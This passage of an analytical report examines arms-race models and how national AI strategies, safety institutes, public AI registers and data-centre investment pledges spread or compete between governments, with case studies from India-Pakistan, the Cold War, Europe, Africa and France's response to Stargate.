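The best evidence for Richardson's model comes from India and Pakistan. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) uses them as its example of a classic action-reaction process. Smith later described the relationship as fairly stable from 1962 to 1997, after which it seemed to break down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. However, *Arms Race, Military Expenditure and Economic Growth in India* (Hou, 2009) reports robust evidence of an enduring race even after allowing for such a break.

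In *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, Sheikh and Aslam (2015) also found one for 1972 to 2010. They estimated one equation per country, using a method designed for variables that affect each other within the same year. Pakistan's spending rose by 45 cents for each dollar increase in India's, and India's rose by $2.21 for each dollar increase in Pakistan's.

Sheikh and Aslam's Indian equation is the Pakistani one rearranged. Solving the Pakistani equation for the change in India's spending reproduces every coefficient in the Indian equation, apart from rounding. For example, 2.21 is 1 divided by 0.45. The two equations therefore describe a single relationship, so the two apparently strong reactions aren't evidence that each country responds to the other.

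They also ran a simpler test that avoids this problem by using only the previous year's spending, and neither country's reaction to the other was statistically significant. Taken literally, the estimates imply a runaway race, since ab (about 0.0023) exceeds mn (about 0.0007), but three of the four coefficients could easily be zero. The budgets don't suggest a runaway race either. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, average Indian spending rose by 52 percent after inflation, while Pakistan's fell by 13 percent.

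An older study by Deger and Sen, which Sheikh and Aslam review, found that Pakistan responded to India's spending between 1960 and 1985 but India did not respond to Pakistan's. This resembles the one-sided case in the table, and it is plausible because India is much larger and has other rivals, including China.

### Many countries at once

Researchers can compare many countries instead of relying on a single pair. In *Determining Military Expenditures*, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. For each country, they added up the military spending of its rivals, and separately that of all the countries that could affect its security, most of them neighbours. The spending of this wider group had a clear positive effect on a country's own spending, while the effect of rivals' spending was small and statistically insignificant.

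One proposed explanation is that armed forces want the equipment their neighbours have, whether or not they feel threatened. That would be emulation, not a race. But neighbours also share regional wars and crises, which could produce some of the same pattern.

Dunne and Smith conclude that reaction coefficients are unlikely to stay constant over time and that a two-country model leaves out too much context. If so, a single estimate of the coefficient for a whole rivalry averages periods when the country reacted strongly with periods when it hardly reacted. The model's poor record therefore does not prove that rivals ignore each other, but it does mean that open hostility is a bad guide to whether one country's budget depends on the other's.

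### Arming by choice

Even an accurate estimate of *a* wouldn't show whether a country was right to react. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether an arms build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the threat is real and the alternatives are worse, the build-up is rational even if it leads to war. Other build-ups don't suit the state's circumstances, perhaps because the armed forces or their suppliers pushed for them, and the resulting races leave the state less secure. Glaser regards these suboptimal races as the dangerous ones.

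Whether a build-up is suboptimal depends partly on what the rival wants. Glaser's later article *Fear Factor* (2024) contrasts greedy states, which the standard advice is to deter, with insecure ones. An insecure state may see a defensive build-up as a threat and arm in turn, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Richardson's coefficient *a* is the same whether a country is reacting to a greedy rival or an insecure one.

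Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, criticises the formal models for leaving out basic features of arms races. In Richardson's equations, states make no choices. In models based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, states choose whether to arm but cannot use their weapons. Some later models allow attacks but don't let arms accumulate from one period to the next.

In Fearon's model, two equal states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms, and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least r times as many units as the defender. If conquest is worth enough compared with the cost of building, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. This happens when each has the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(r − 1). If an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, each state stops at 2 units. If it needs 1.5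 times as many, each stops at 3, and if it needs only 1.1 times as many, each stops at 11. If an attacker can win with equal numbers, the states never stop building.

Countries in Richardson's model stop building arms because it becomes too expensive, while those in Fearon's stop because they are safe enough. How soon they reach that point depends on how much a rival could build before anybody noticed. In Fearon's model, both states build at the same time, each expecting the other to build too. A researcher who looked only at the totals would see the two arsenals rise together and might mistakenly infer that each state was reacting to the other's latest addition.

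### The dispute over the Cold War

The nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-known supposed example of an action-reaction race. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) dispute the claim that American weapons programmes drove Soviet ones and that American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint.

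Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". A 1969 estimate put Soviet spending on strategic forces at $16–18 billion a year and rising, while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion. A former official said that when the United States removed the multiple warheads from its land-based missiles, Moscow did not follow.

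Brown's remark is weaker evidence than it seems. In Richardson's model, a country that reacts strongly can keep building while its rival cuts, if it hasn't yet reached the level it is heading for. Suppose b = 0.4, n = 0.5 and h = 10, and the Soviet Union has 60 units when the United States cuts from 100 to 80. The cut slows Soviet building from 20 units a year to 12, but doesn't stop it. To show that the Soviet Union doesn't react, one would have to know how much it would have built without the cut.

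The spending figures and the lack of a response on warheads are better evidence, as is a 1995 study for the Pentagon that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite. The study concluded that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its own arms industry. On this account, missile counts are a poor measure of the Soviet reaction.

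Trachtenberg and colleagues don't deny that the two sides influenced each other. They describe the United States as trying to preserve its deterrent against a huge Soviet build-up, which in Richardson's terms is a large *a* and a small *b*. Much of their evidence for this comes from interviews with former American officials, who are better placed to explain American motives than Soviet ones. They also quote an official history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence". The same history rejected sweeping claims about relentless Soviet designs and about action-reaction cycles, so it doesn't fully support either view.

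Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the action-reaction idea in 1974 as a "portentous tautology". Paul Warnke, later Carter's chief arms negotiator, replied in an essay titled "Apes on a Treadmill". According to a defence of Warnke published by the Arms Control Association, he wrote it to expose the absurdity of Wohlstetter's claim that America was losing the race, when both superpowers were racing ahead.

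A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018) warned that the United States and Russia might soon be locked into a cycle in which each assumes the worst about the other's new weapons and deploys more of its own. The commentary describes how such a cycle would work but doesn't measure how much of either arsenal results from it.

### What x and y would be for AI

To apply Richardson's equations to AI, a researcher has to decide what the two countries are accumulating. For example, a government alarmed by its rival's new national computing centre might exempt private data centres from tax. Whether this response appears in the data depends on which quantity the researcher chooses to measure.

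A reaction through tax relief or export controls wouldn't appear in public spending. Much government spending on AI is also spread across ministries or hidden in defence budgets, and it is hard to compare in a common currency because salaries differ between countries. But governments decide their own budgets, so a reaction in public spending would at least be a reaction by a government.

The tax exemption might well raise private investment, but so would a new product that excites investors. After the release of ChatGPT, investment in AI companies could rise in both countries at once, and in a regression this might look as if each country was reacting to the other. Firms also compete with other firms in their own country and invest abroad. If x is private investment, a and b would reflect both government policy and ordinary business decisions, so even a large gap between American and Chinese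 investment is hard to interpret.

Computing power is more like warheads, in that it is physical and can in principle be counted. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's power in AI by its total computing capacity and by the number of advanced models it can field in each generation. But if chips do a third more calculations per dollar each year, two governments with fixed budgets will both show exponential growth in capacity without reacting to anything. Data centres built because of the tax exemption may also not open for years, so the response would appear late.

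Trade restrictions also make reaction coefficients harder to interpret. In Richardson's equations, a rival's arms can only make a country build faster. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a country can also respond by damaging its rival's ability to grow, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips. If a country restricts chip exports because it leads in computing power, and its rival's growth slows as a result, a regression might give the rival a negative reaction coefficient even though both governments were responding to each other as hard as they could.

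Governments probably worry most about capability, meaning what the systems can do, and it is also the hardest of these to measure. Many tests have a maximum score, so even a runaway race would appear to level off as systems approached that score. When a company publishes a model that anyone can download, capability rises in the rival country too, without any decision by its government.

Some AI capabilities are also secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory study of competing AI firms, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal systems only after a delay, and shows that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. This delay is the equivalent of unobserved arms building in Fearon's model. Secrecy can also mislead researchers about the order of events. If a developer has a system in January but releases it in July, a rival government that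 learned of it through espionage and responded in April would seem to have moved first.

Public spending is the best of these choices for testing whether governments respond to each other, provided the researcher dates it by when governments commit the money and records tax relief and export controls separately. Capability would be better for studying who is ahead. The Soviet example suggests that a study of spending alone could still miss a reaction if governments respond to a rival's technical advances by changing what they buy rather than how much they spend.

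No published estimate of a and b for AI appears to exist. Clancy and Naugle's model connects two rival countries and allows for an AI arms race if each begins to base its decisions on the other's relative power, but it consists of diagrams and hypothetical growth curves, and they leave numerical simulation to later work. Game models such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyse what countries have reason to do rather than measuring what they did.

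A shortage of data may be one reason. Yearly figures from 2017 to 2025 would give only nine observations per country for estimating the model's reaction, cost and grievance terms. Dunne and Smith found a stable relationship between India's and Pakistan's defence budgets using 35 years of data, but it broke down soon afterwards.

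## Emulation and learning in national AI strategies

Nine years of spending data are too few to estimate how strongly governments react to each other. But their strategies are public, and researchers have compared dozens of them. Copying a paragraph takes almost no effort, so if governments influence each other at all, the influence should be easiest to find in these texts.

### What 74 strategies have in common

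Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the African Union, the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. On the first reading they built a codebook, a list of what strategies tend to contain, divided into goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles. Broad entries include narrower ones, so "support national AI research" includes training more graduate students. On the second reading they copied every matching passage into a spreadsheet and, for each strategy, marked an entry 1 if the strategy contained it and 0 if it didn't. They then added up the 1s for each year of publication.

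| Element | Strategies containing it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The strategies agree much less on specifics. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, fewer than 30 focus on legislation, and fewer than 35 mention human dignity. Faveri and Bhasin call this divergence within convergence, and warn that ethical language without specific commitments may erode public trust. The figure for national security may be low only because governments deal with it elsewhere, as Canada did in its 2026 defence industrial strategy.

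Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the strategies converged, and did so faster after 2020. Their totals are stronger evidence of similarity than of convergence. Only three of the 74 strategies lack support for research. Even if all three were among the 35 published by the end of 2020, the share supporting research could have risen only from 91 to 100 percent. For ethical use, the largest possible rise is from 83 to 100 percent. The strategies were therefore similar on both points almost from the beginning. Convergence is more plausible for narrower principles such as reliability and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached a decision), which Faveri and Bhasin found more often after 2020. But they plotted numbers of strategies rather than percentages, because some years had so few strategies that percentages would have fluctuated widely.

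Other features of the method make governments look more alike than they are. Its headings are broad, so Egypt's platform linking universities with industry and Ireland's research networks both count as support for research. It also counts updated strategies separately, so if a government repeats a paragraph from its first strategy in its second, that counts as two cases of agreement.

Faveri and Bhasin also say they excluded 11 strategies that were not in English, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English. Six of the 20 are from Spanish-speaking Latin America, where one might expect governments to borrow from each other most easily.

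### Regional strategies as templates

African national strategies match their regional strategy most closely. Only two of their goals are missing from the African Union's continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used it as a blueprint.

Africa's early national AI strategies could not have followed the African Union's, which was adopted in 2024. According to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2020), Rwanda (2022) and Benin (2023), among others, already had strategies by then. The African Union may have borrowed from these countries, or all of them may have used the same outside sources. Later adopters such as Kenya could have followed the African Union. One test is whether African strategies written after 2024 match the African Union's more closely than earlier ones do.

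The EU has a similar timing problem, since the regional text in the comparison is from 2025 and most member states' strategies are older. But the European Commission had issued an earlier plan in December 2018. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) report in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* that this plan required every member state to have a strategy by the middle of 2019. Many governments missed the deadline, but a large number began drafting. The requirement probably explains part of the 2019 peak in publications, and it is closer to coordination from above than to emulation or learning.

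Coordination more clearly affected whether member states had AI strategies than what those strategies said. Member states agree with the Commission on economic goals, skills and regulation. They put less emphasis on diversity and inclusion, which the Commission stresses, and mention human rights and national security more often. This contradicts the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023), which cites diversity and inclusion as language that many EU countries took from the EU's plan. Some countries may have done so, but by Faveri and Bhasin's count it isn't the general pattern.

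The Nordic-Baltic strategy overlaps least with the national ones. It shares five goals and ten approaches with them, mostly general commitments to ethics, democracy and transparency. It has no counterpart to the national plans to attract specialists or support start-ups. Faveri and Bhasin describe it as a declaration of values. If close neighbours with a joint strategy still choose different measures, a regional text alone probably doesn't make national plans alike.

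### Groups that don't match the three blocs

Commentators often distinguish an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. If other governments were emulating these models, their strategies should fall into three groups.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest AI strategies of 56 countries and found four groups, none of which matches a bloc. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not depend on keywords, so two strategies could score similarly even if they used different vocabulary.

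The United States shares a group with Britain and Australia, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia and several EU members, including Italy and Sweden. France and Germany are in another group with Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. China's group includes India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia, and few people would say that India or Japan follows a Chinese model. The strategies in the fourth group, which includes Finland, Jamaica and the United Arab Emirates, treat all eight themes lightly.

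Singh and colleagues, at George Mason University, used topic modelling and found seven groups among the strategies of 54 countries. One group consists of EU members. Four others are Spain with Latin America, Britain with mostly former British territories, Germany with Switzerland, and Greece with Cyprus. Thailand, South Korea, Ukraine and Mauritius form a group that emphasises farming and entrepreneurs, while the United States, China and Japan form one that emphasises basic science. Singh and colleagues compare national strategies to outfits from a shared "AI wardrobe", in which some clothes are new and others are "hand-me-downs" from another country.

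The two studies agree that countries do not form three blocs but disagree about which countries belong together. The George Mason study puts Britain and India in the same group, and likewise the United States and China, but Antoine and Chalmers's study separates both pairs. If the groups resulted from governments copying each other, one would expect different methods to find roughly the same groups.

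Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of documents. Antoine and Chalmers used the American Action Plan of 2025, and note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere. Another part comes from language. The words that define the British-influenced group include "centre" and "discussion paper", which may reflect spelling and civil-service habits more than AI policy. One of the defining words of the Latin American group is "axis", a machine translation of the Spanish *eje*, which here means a main line of a plan.

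A later article, George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025), nevertheless suggests that some Latin American governments took their *ejes* from Spain's strategy, and that colonial and linguistic ties still affect whom governments learn from. Its author had noticed officials from Spain, Latin America and the Caribbean at the same AI conference in 2023. The hypothesis is reasonable, but *eje* is an ordinary heading in Spanish-language government plans. A placebo test would check whether Spanish and Latin American plans for water or housing use the same headings. If they do, the headings are not evidence of influence on AI policy.

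Few governments seem to have copied a whole design. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 countries' strategies high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management, and found only three pairs with identical ratings: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. If all 729 possible combinations of ratings were equally likely, about one of the 561 pairs of countries would match by chance. Some combinations are surely more common than others, which would raise that number, so three matches are weak evidence of copying.

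None of these studies compares the texts sentence by sentence. Software that detects reused passages could do this quickly, and a long passage found in two strategies would be much stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared theme.

### Shared goals and different instruments

Radu found that all 25 national AI strategies she compared deal with problems such as retraining workers and governing data, but with "different sets of solutions". Some include subsidies, tax credits for small firms or rules that require public bodies to buy AI, while others only acknowledge that such incentives exist. A few governments want to lead in setting technical standards, but most defer to international ones.

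This pattern suggests emulation rather than learning. A government learning from a neighbour's success would want the instrument that produced it, such as a tax credit that had persuaded small firms to adopt AI, and would have less reason to copy the neighbour's stated goals. A government that wants to look modern and responsible can copy only the goals, because other governments, investors and journalists will notice a missing chapter on ethics sooner than a missing tax credit. Goals are also easier to adopt, since a chapter on ethics needs no approval from the finance ministry.

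Fifty-nine strategies state an ambition to lead. Learning is hard to credit for this, since most of these countries can't become world leaders. Emulation is a better explanation, although competition may contribute too. Some governments aim only to lead their region, and a small country that calls itself a regional hub may be addressing foreign investors.

But governments could produce the same pattern without reading each other's strategies. AI raises similar questions everywhere about jobs, privacy and the supply of specialists, so governments responding separately would arrive at similar goals. They would choose different instruments because their budgets, industries and ministries differ.

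To tell the two apart, one would have to look for measures that don't suit the country that adopted them, since a government reacting to its own problems has little reason to choose these. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, argue that many African AI policies are of this kind, because governments are drafting them without considering their feasibility or possible effects. In 12 African countries they found useful existing rules, such as banks' procedures for managing statistical models and provisions on human oversight in laws on electronic transactions. Governments that pass over such rules in favour of a new AI framework may be following an international fashion. However, this is an interpretation, because the study did not trace why officials had overlooked the existing rules.

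### Inside the drafting committees

Outsiders rarely see the drafts and minutes that would show directly where a strategy's contents came from. Bucher and colleagues had unusually close access to the drafting process, because one of them sat for six months on three national committees that were drafting AI strategies. They also interviewed three policy experts who had helped to write strategies, and analysed 22 European strategies published between September 2017 and February 2020.

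The interviews suggest that drafters thought hard about rhetoric. One adviser said the aim was a "political mandate for action", with general goals that would justify later laws and spending. Another recalled that one country's president "imposed the rhetoric". The same adviser said that one strategy grew out of fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution, and another out of a wish to be the region's innovation hub. Drafters also wanted to calm what one adviser called media "hysteria" about AI.

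The published strategies all link AI to national pride, warn of what the country might lose, and then offer hope if it acts. Belgium's strategy warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind", and the Czech one refers to a "global race for technological dominance". The Czech strategy also points out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". Bucher and colleagues interpret these recurring storylines as a sign that governments draw on a shared repertoire.

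The drafters clearly looked abroad. Finland's strategy discusses the lead of the United States and China, and Iceland's compares the country with its Nordic neighbours. But these passages compare countries' positions, not the effects of their policies. A ranking can show a minister that Finland is behind, but not which Chinese or American policy, if any, would help it catch up.

Bucher and colleagues also discuss why drafters might prefer familiar storylines. A strategy that resembles everyone else's is safer for officials because critics can attack an unusual approach more easily than an international norm. Guenduez and Mettler proposed this explanation in an earlier study, and Bucher and colleagues say their informal observations in the committees are consistent with it. If this is right, officials are emulating other governments to avoid blame, with little regard for whether the policy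 works.

This is the best available evidence on how drafters borrow, but it is limited. Bucher and colleagues used the committee observations as background and to check their interpretations. They don't document anyone copying from a foreign text or identify which earlier strategy, if any, a committee consulted. All the strategies they analysed predate ChatGPT, so later drafters may have worked differently.

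### Consultants and development agencies

Two governments can end up with similar strategies because the same organisations advised both. In its *Ghana National AI Strategy*, Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation credits support from FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ, and from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital policy across the continent. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* notes that GIZ and UN bodies supported policy drafting in both Ghana and Kenya. ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa, lists the World Economic Forum, UNESCO and The Future Society, a non-profit, among the other outside bodies active in African AI policy.

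Kiito Shilongo, a policy researcher at Mozilla and one of Plantinga's co-authors, thinks "copying" is the wrong word for what happens. She told Techpoint Africa, for its article *Africa's AI policy*, that staff of French, German and other foreign development agencies take part in drafting and are "guided by what they have already done in their countries". European ideas can therefore reach an African strategy through these staff, even if no African official has read a European strategy.

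Private consultants sell a similar service. BCG's *Framing a National AI Strategy with ASPIRE* presents a framework that the consultancy developed while advising governments. Its six elements are ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem. Two clients might both organize their strategies around these elements without knowing about each other's plans. BCG also reviewed about 50 existing strategies, so governments that never hired it may indirectly influence its clients.

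It is difficult to tell from the published strategies whether shared consultants are a channel for diffusion or an alternative to it. If a consultant passes one government's choices on to another, that is diffusion, but if the consultant invented the framework and sold it to both, neither government influenced the other.

Countries that share an adviser don't always produce the same strategy. Ghana and Rwanda both worked with FAIR Forward, but Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye of University College Dublin found large differences between their policies. According to Techpoint Africa's account of the research, Rwanda's policy stresses national security and control over data, partly because of the 1994 genocide. Ghana's strategy emphasises development and presents AI as a way to attract foreign investors. In a summary for the university, Kwarkye describes AI policymaking in both countries as "profoundly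 political". The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that outside advisers can shape the language of a strategy without determining the government's priorities.

### Benchmarking foreign strategies

A government that studies foreign strategies is learning, and not just emulating, only if it finds out how well those strategies worked.

Many governments commission studies of other countries' AI strategies. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, examines four countries, including Britain and Denmark, for ideas that Dutch policy could use. Clingendael selected them for strong AI policies or for leadership in a field such as AI safety. It chose Denmark, for example, because the country moved early and had an extensive strategy and the resources to carry it out. Meeting these criteria isn't evidence that the strategy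 has helped Danish firms or hospitals. Clingendael advises the Netherlands to start from its own interests and strengths rather than simply replicate existing strategies.

Singapore's government also had consultants review ten other countries, according to Irish Tech News' *The global AI arms race*. The consultants chose from the top 20 countries, using similar GDP as one criterion, and favoured a ranking of AI readiness that covers governance, skills and public services. Ranking countries partly by their governance and then studying them to find out which policies succeed is somewhat circular, because a country can score well by having those policies. Civil Service College Singapore's *Strategising AI at the National Level* also gives Singapore's officials an overview of foreign strategies, including Germany's ambition to make "AI made in Germany" a mark of quality.

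Reviews like these make it plausible that countries influence each other's strategies, and the Dutch advice against replication shows that studying other countries need not lead to copying them. But the reviews are weak evidence of learning, because they compare plans, reputations and capacity, not results. To compare results, the consultants would have needed to know what each country would have achieved without its strategy. Researchers who tried to estimate this for digital government and diplomatic capacity found only small and uncertain effects.

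### AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes spread much faster than strategies did. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Britain and the United States both announced one around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May, and Canada and South Korea in November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate through a network of such institutes. The network first met that November.

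The first adopters had almost no results to learn from. Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce that was only a few months old when the United States announced its own institute, and Japan acted three months later. ChatGPT and its successors had alarmed all of these governments at about the same time. This common shock explains part of the timing, but not why so many governments chose the same new type of institution, with the same name, when they could have given the work to existing regulators. The summits probably explain that choice, because governments met there, discussed the British model and made public commitments. This process mixed emulation with open coordination.

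Canada and South Korea were in a better position because, by November 2024, the British institute had been running for a year and had published tests of several models. Officials elsewhere could learn from it how to recruit staff, get access to companies' models and design tests. They still couldn't know whether the institutes made AI safer, the result that matters most.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain said it now wanted to concentrate on crime and national security, and the new American administration said it wanted to favour innovation. Neither government cited test results as a reason, so the name changes aren't evidence of learning either.

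It may be evidence of influence. Britain made its announcement three days after Vice President Vance, at a summit in Paris, criticised the emphasis on AI safety. Three days is too short to plan a reorganisation, but the new administration's views were already known, and the British government had reasons to want good relations with it. The American change has a simpler domestic explanation, since a new president had taken office in January. Any influence may therefore have run only from Washington to Britain.

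### Revised strategies and meetings between officials

Governments revising a strategy have more experience to draw on than those writing their first, because they can ask which earlier measures worked, at home and abroad. Egypt published a second strategy in 2025, five years after its first, and the OECD reports that Mauritius planned to update its 2018 strategy in 2026. The United States revised its research plan for AI in 2019 and 2023.

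A government that had learned from earlier AI strategies would use its revised strategy to drop a measure that failed, or justify a new one by its measured effect in another country. Faveri and Bhasin's data don't show whether this happens, because they record which elements a strategy contains but not the reasons for them. Faveri and Bhasin do warn that governments tend to add new measures without removing old ones. Counting what governments removed between a first and a second strategy would test learning better than another count of what they included.

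The best-documented change in the second generation of strategies is a greater emphasis on computing power and control over data. Governments could have made this change without learning from each other's strategies, because large AI models need a great many chips and every government could see this after 2022. Rivalry may also have contributed, since access to chips had become a subject of trade disputes.

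Officials do have opportunities to exchange experience. The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network (2025) has met regularly since 2021 for mutual learning and joint advocacy. In March 2026 the OECD, with French and British support, brought together officials from 12 African countries in Nairobi. Some of the discussion concerned results, for example that farmers take up AI advice when they can see that it raises yields or cuts costs, and that many projects lack money for maintenance after the pilot phase. A ministry that changes its plans because of such findings is learning. But these lessons concern particular projects rather than national strategies, and the OECD still recommends that African governments make such exchanges regular.

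Regulatory sandboxes are the best candidate for a case of learning about a policy instrument. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a new product under supervision before the normal rules apply. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that African interest in sandboxes for AI may come from earlier experience with financial technology. If so, officials are relying on something that regulators had already tried in another industry. There are fewer results for AI itself. Senegal, for example, plans a sandbox as part of its start-up policy, but the OECD reports that it isn't operating yet.

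### Public registers of government AI

Registers of the AI systems that public bodies use are easier to compare than strategies because they are lists with defined fields. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first to publish one, and national governments followed. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* examined national registers and two international catalogues, with 8,368 entries from 72 countries. It checked which of 23 fields each register includes, such as the system's purpose, its risks and the responsible agency.

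For each pair of registers, the study calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields in both registers divided by the number in at least one. If two registers have ten fields each and share seven, they have 13 different fields between them and a similarity of 7/13, or about 0.54. The average over all 120 pairs was 0.53.

If governments copy the latest designs, registers that started at about the same time should resemble each other more. Pairs that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the rest. When the study shuffled the starting years among the registers many times, about 18 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the difference is not statistically significant. The registers also did not fall into clear regional groups, although the most similar pair, Chile's and Colombia's, are both from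 Latin America.

This doesn't rule out borrowing. If every government had copied one early register, pairs that started far apart would be as similar as pairs that started close together, and the test would find nothing. There are also few registers, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. The study does show that governments adopted the same kind of instrument with quite different contents. As with the strategies, the general idea seems to have spread further than the details.

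Governments planning a register have one result to learn from. The American register has the most fields, 21, but officials completed only 55 percent of the requested information on average. Argentina's register has five fields and Singapore's has eight, and both are complete. A government creating a new register might reasonably ask for less information or enforce a long form more strictly.

The registers contain much less information about whether government AI works. All of them name each system and the agency responsible, but only the French and American registers include questions about external evaluation, and only the Dutch and American ones include questions about risks. A tax office looking up another country's chatbot can usually learn that it exists and who runs it, but not whether it cut waiting times.

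## Competition for AI investment and computing power

Governments have a reason to outbid each other for data centres, because a company that builds one in France will probably not build the same one in Belgium. By contrast, a government can copy another country's AI register or the ethics chapter of its AI strategy without taking anything away from that country.

### How a rival's offer raises the cost of doing nothing

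If two neighbouring countries both tax company profits at 25 percent and one cuts its rate to 15, the other loses investors it would otherwise have kept, so it has more reason to cut its own rate. This is tax competition, and a subsidy, a fast permit, cheap electricity or looser rules can put the same pressure on a neighbour.

Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure for investors, advertises two conditional discounts on electricity for large data centres: a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour and a reduction in network fees of €5.70 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so it would save about €142 million a year if it qualified for both. A neighbouring government with similar electricity prices would have to offer incentives worth about as much, or expect to lose such projects to France.

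The brochure mainly compares French electricity with other EU countries' electricity. France has the largest electricity surplus in the EU, and its power generation emits 21 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with an EU average of 292. This suggests that France competes for these projects mainly with its neighbours, despite what its president says about the United States.

Bidding between countries for a data centre has a limit. If the data centre would bring one country €100 million in wages and taxes and another €80 million, the second should drop out at €80 million, and the first can win by offering slightly more. The limit rises if ministers also value the data centre for security or status, because they will then pay more than it brings in wages and taxes.

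### Stargate and the replies from Paris and Brussels

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank planned to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. On 9 February, just before an AI summit in Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. Two days later the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. The dates don't show whether the American announcement changed what France or the EU did, although the sequence looks like a race.

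Macron presented France's 109 billion-euro plan as a reply to American AI investment. CGTN's *Macron unveils 109 billion-euro AI investment for France* (2025) quotes him on television calling it France's "equivalent" of Stargate. The next day, he told investors that the sum was "at the right scale" beside recent American announcements (Macron, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

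In the same speech, Macron described the whole €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French. According to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025), €30–50 billion was to come from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Together they account for 46 to 64 percent of the total. For comparison, the French state had put a little over €2.5 billion into AI since 2018.

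Some of the plan was also older than Stargate. Stargardter's list of the pledges in Reuters includes more than €1.2 billion that Amazon had already promised in May 2024. The government also offered investors 35 suitable sites, which it is very unlikely to have found in the 19 days after Trump's announcement. France would probably have announced a large total at its own summit anyway. Macron could compare that total with Stargate's, which may have encouraged officials to count pledges more generously.

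Comparing the French plan with Stargate is doubtful, because Stargate is a single venture and the French figure combines the plans of many companies. The French economy is about a tenth the size of the American one, so a proportional answer to Stargate would have been $50 billion, less than half the equivalent of $112 billion that France announced. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), by the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, used total American computing capacity for AI as the benchmark and concluded that France needed €200–250 billion, about twice what it had announced. Whether the French plan was too large or too small therefore depends on what France was trying to match.

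A year later, the government was measuring progress in sites and gigawatts rather than euros spent. The French Ministry for AI and Digital Affairs' *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) reports that developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts of power. Projects totalling 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth of that, had a site and a commitment to connect them to the grid. These figures also cover projects announced at Choose France, the government's annual investment summit.

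At Choose France in June 2026, Macron announced a record €93 billion in investment, including €75 billion from SoftBank for data centres (Maddyness, 2026). *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) counts only €45 billion of the €93 billion as firm. SoftBank is also one of the companies behind Stargate, so the French and American projects partly depend on the same investor.

The EU's €200 billion was also mostly private. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, said that investors and industry had pledged €150 billion and that the Commission would add €50 billion. The initial public funding would come from existing programmes, such as the EU's research budget, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

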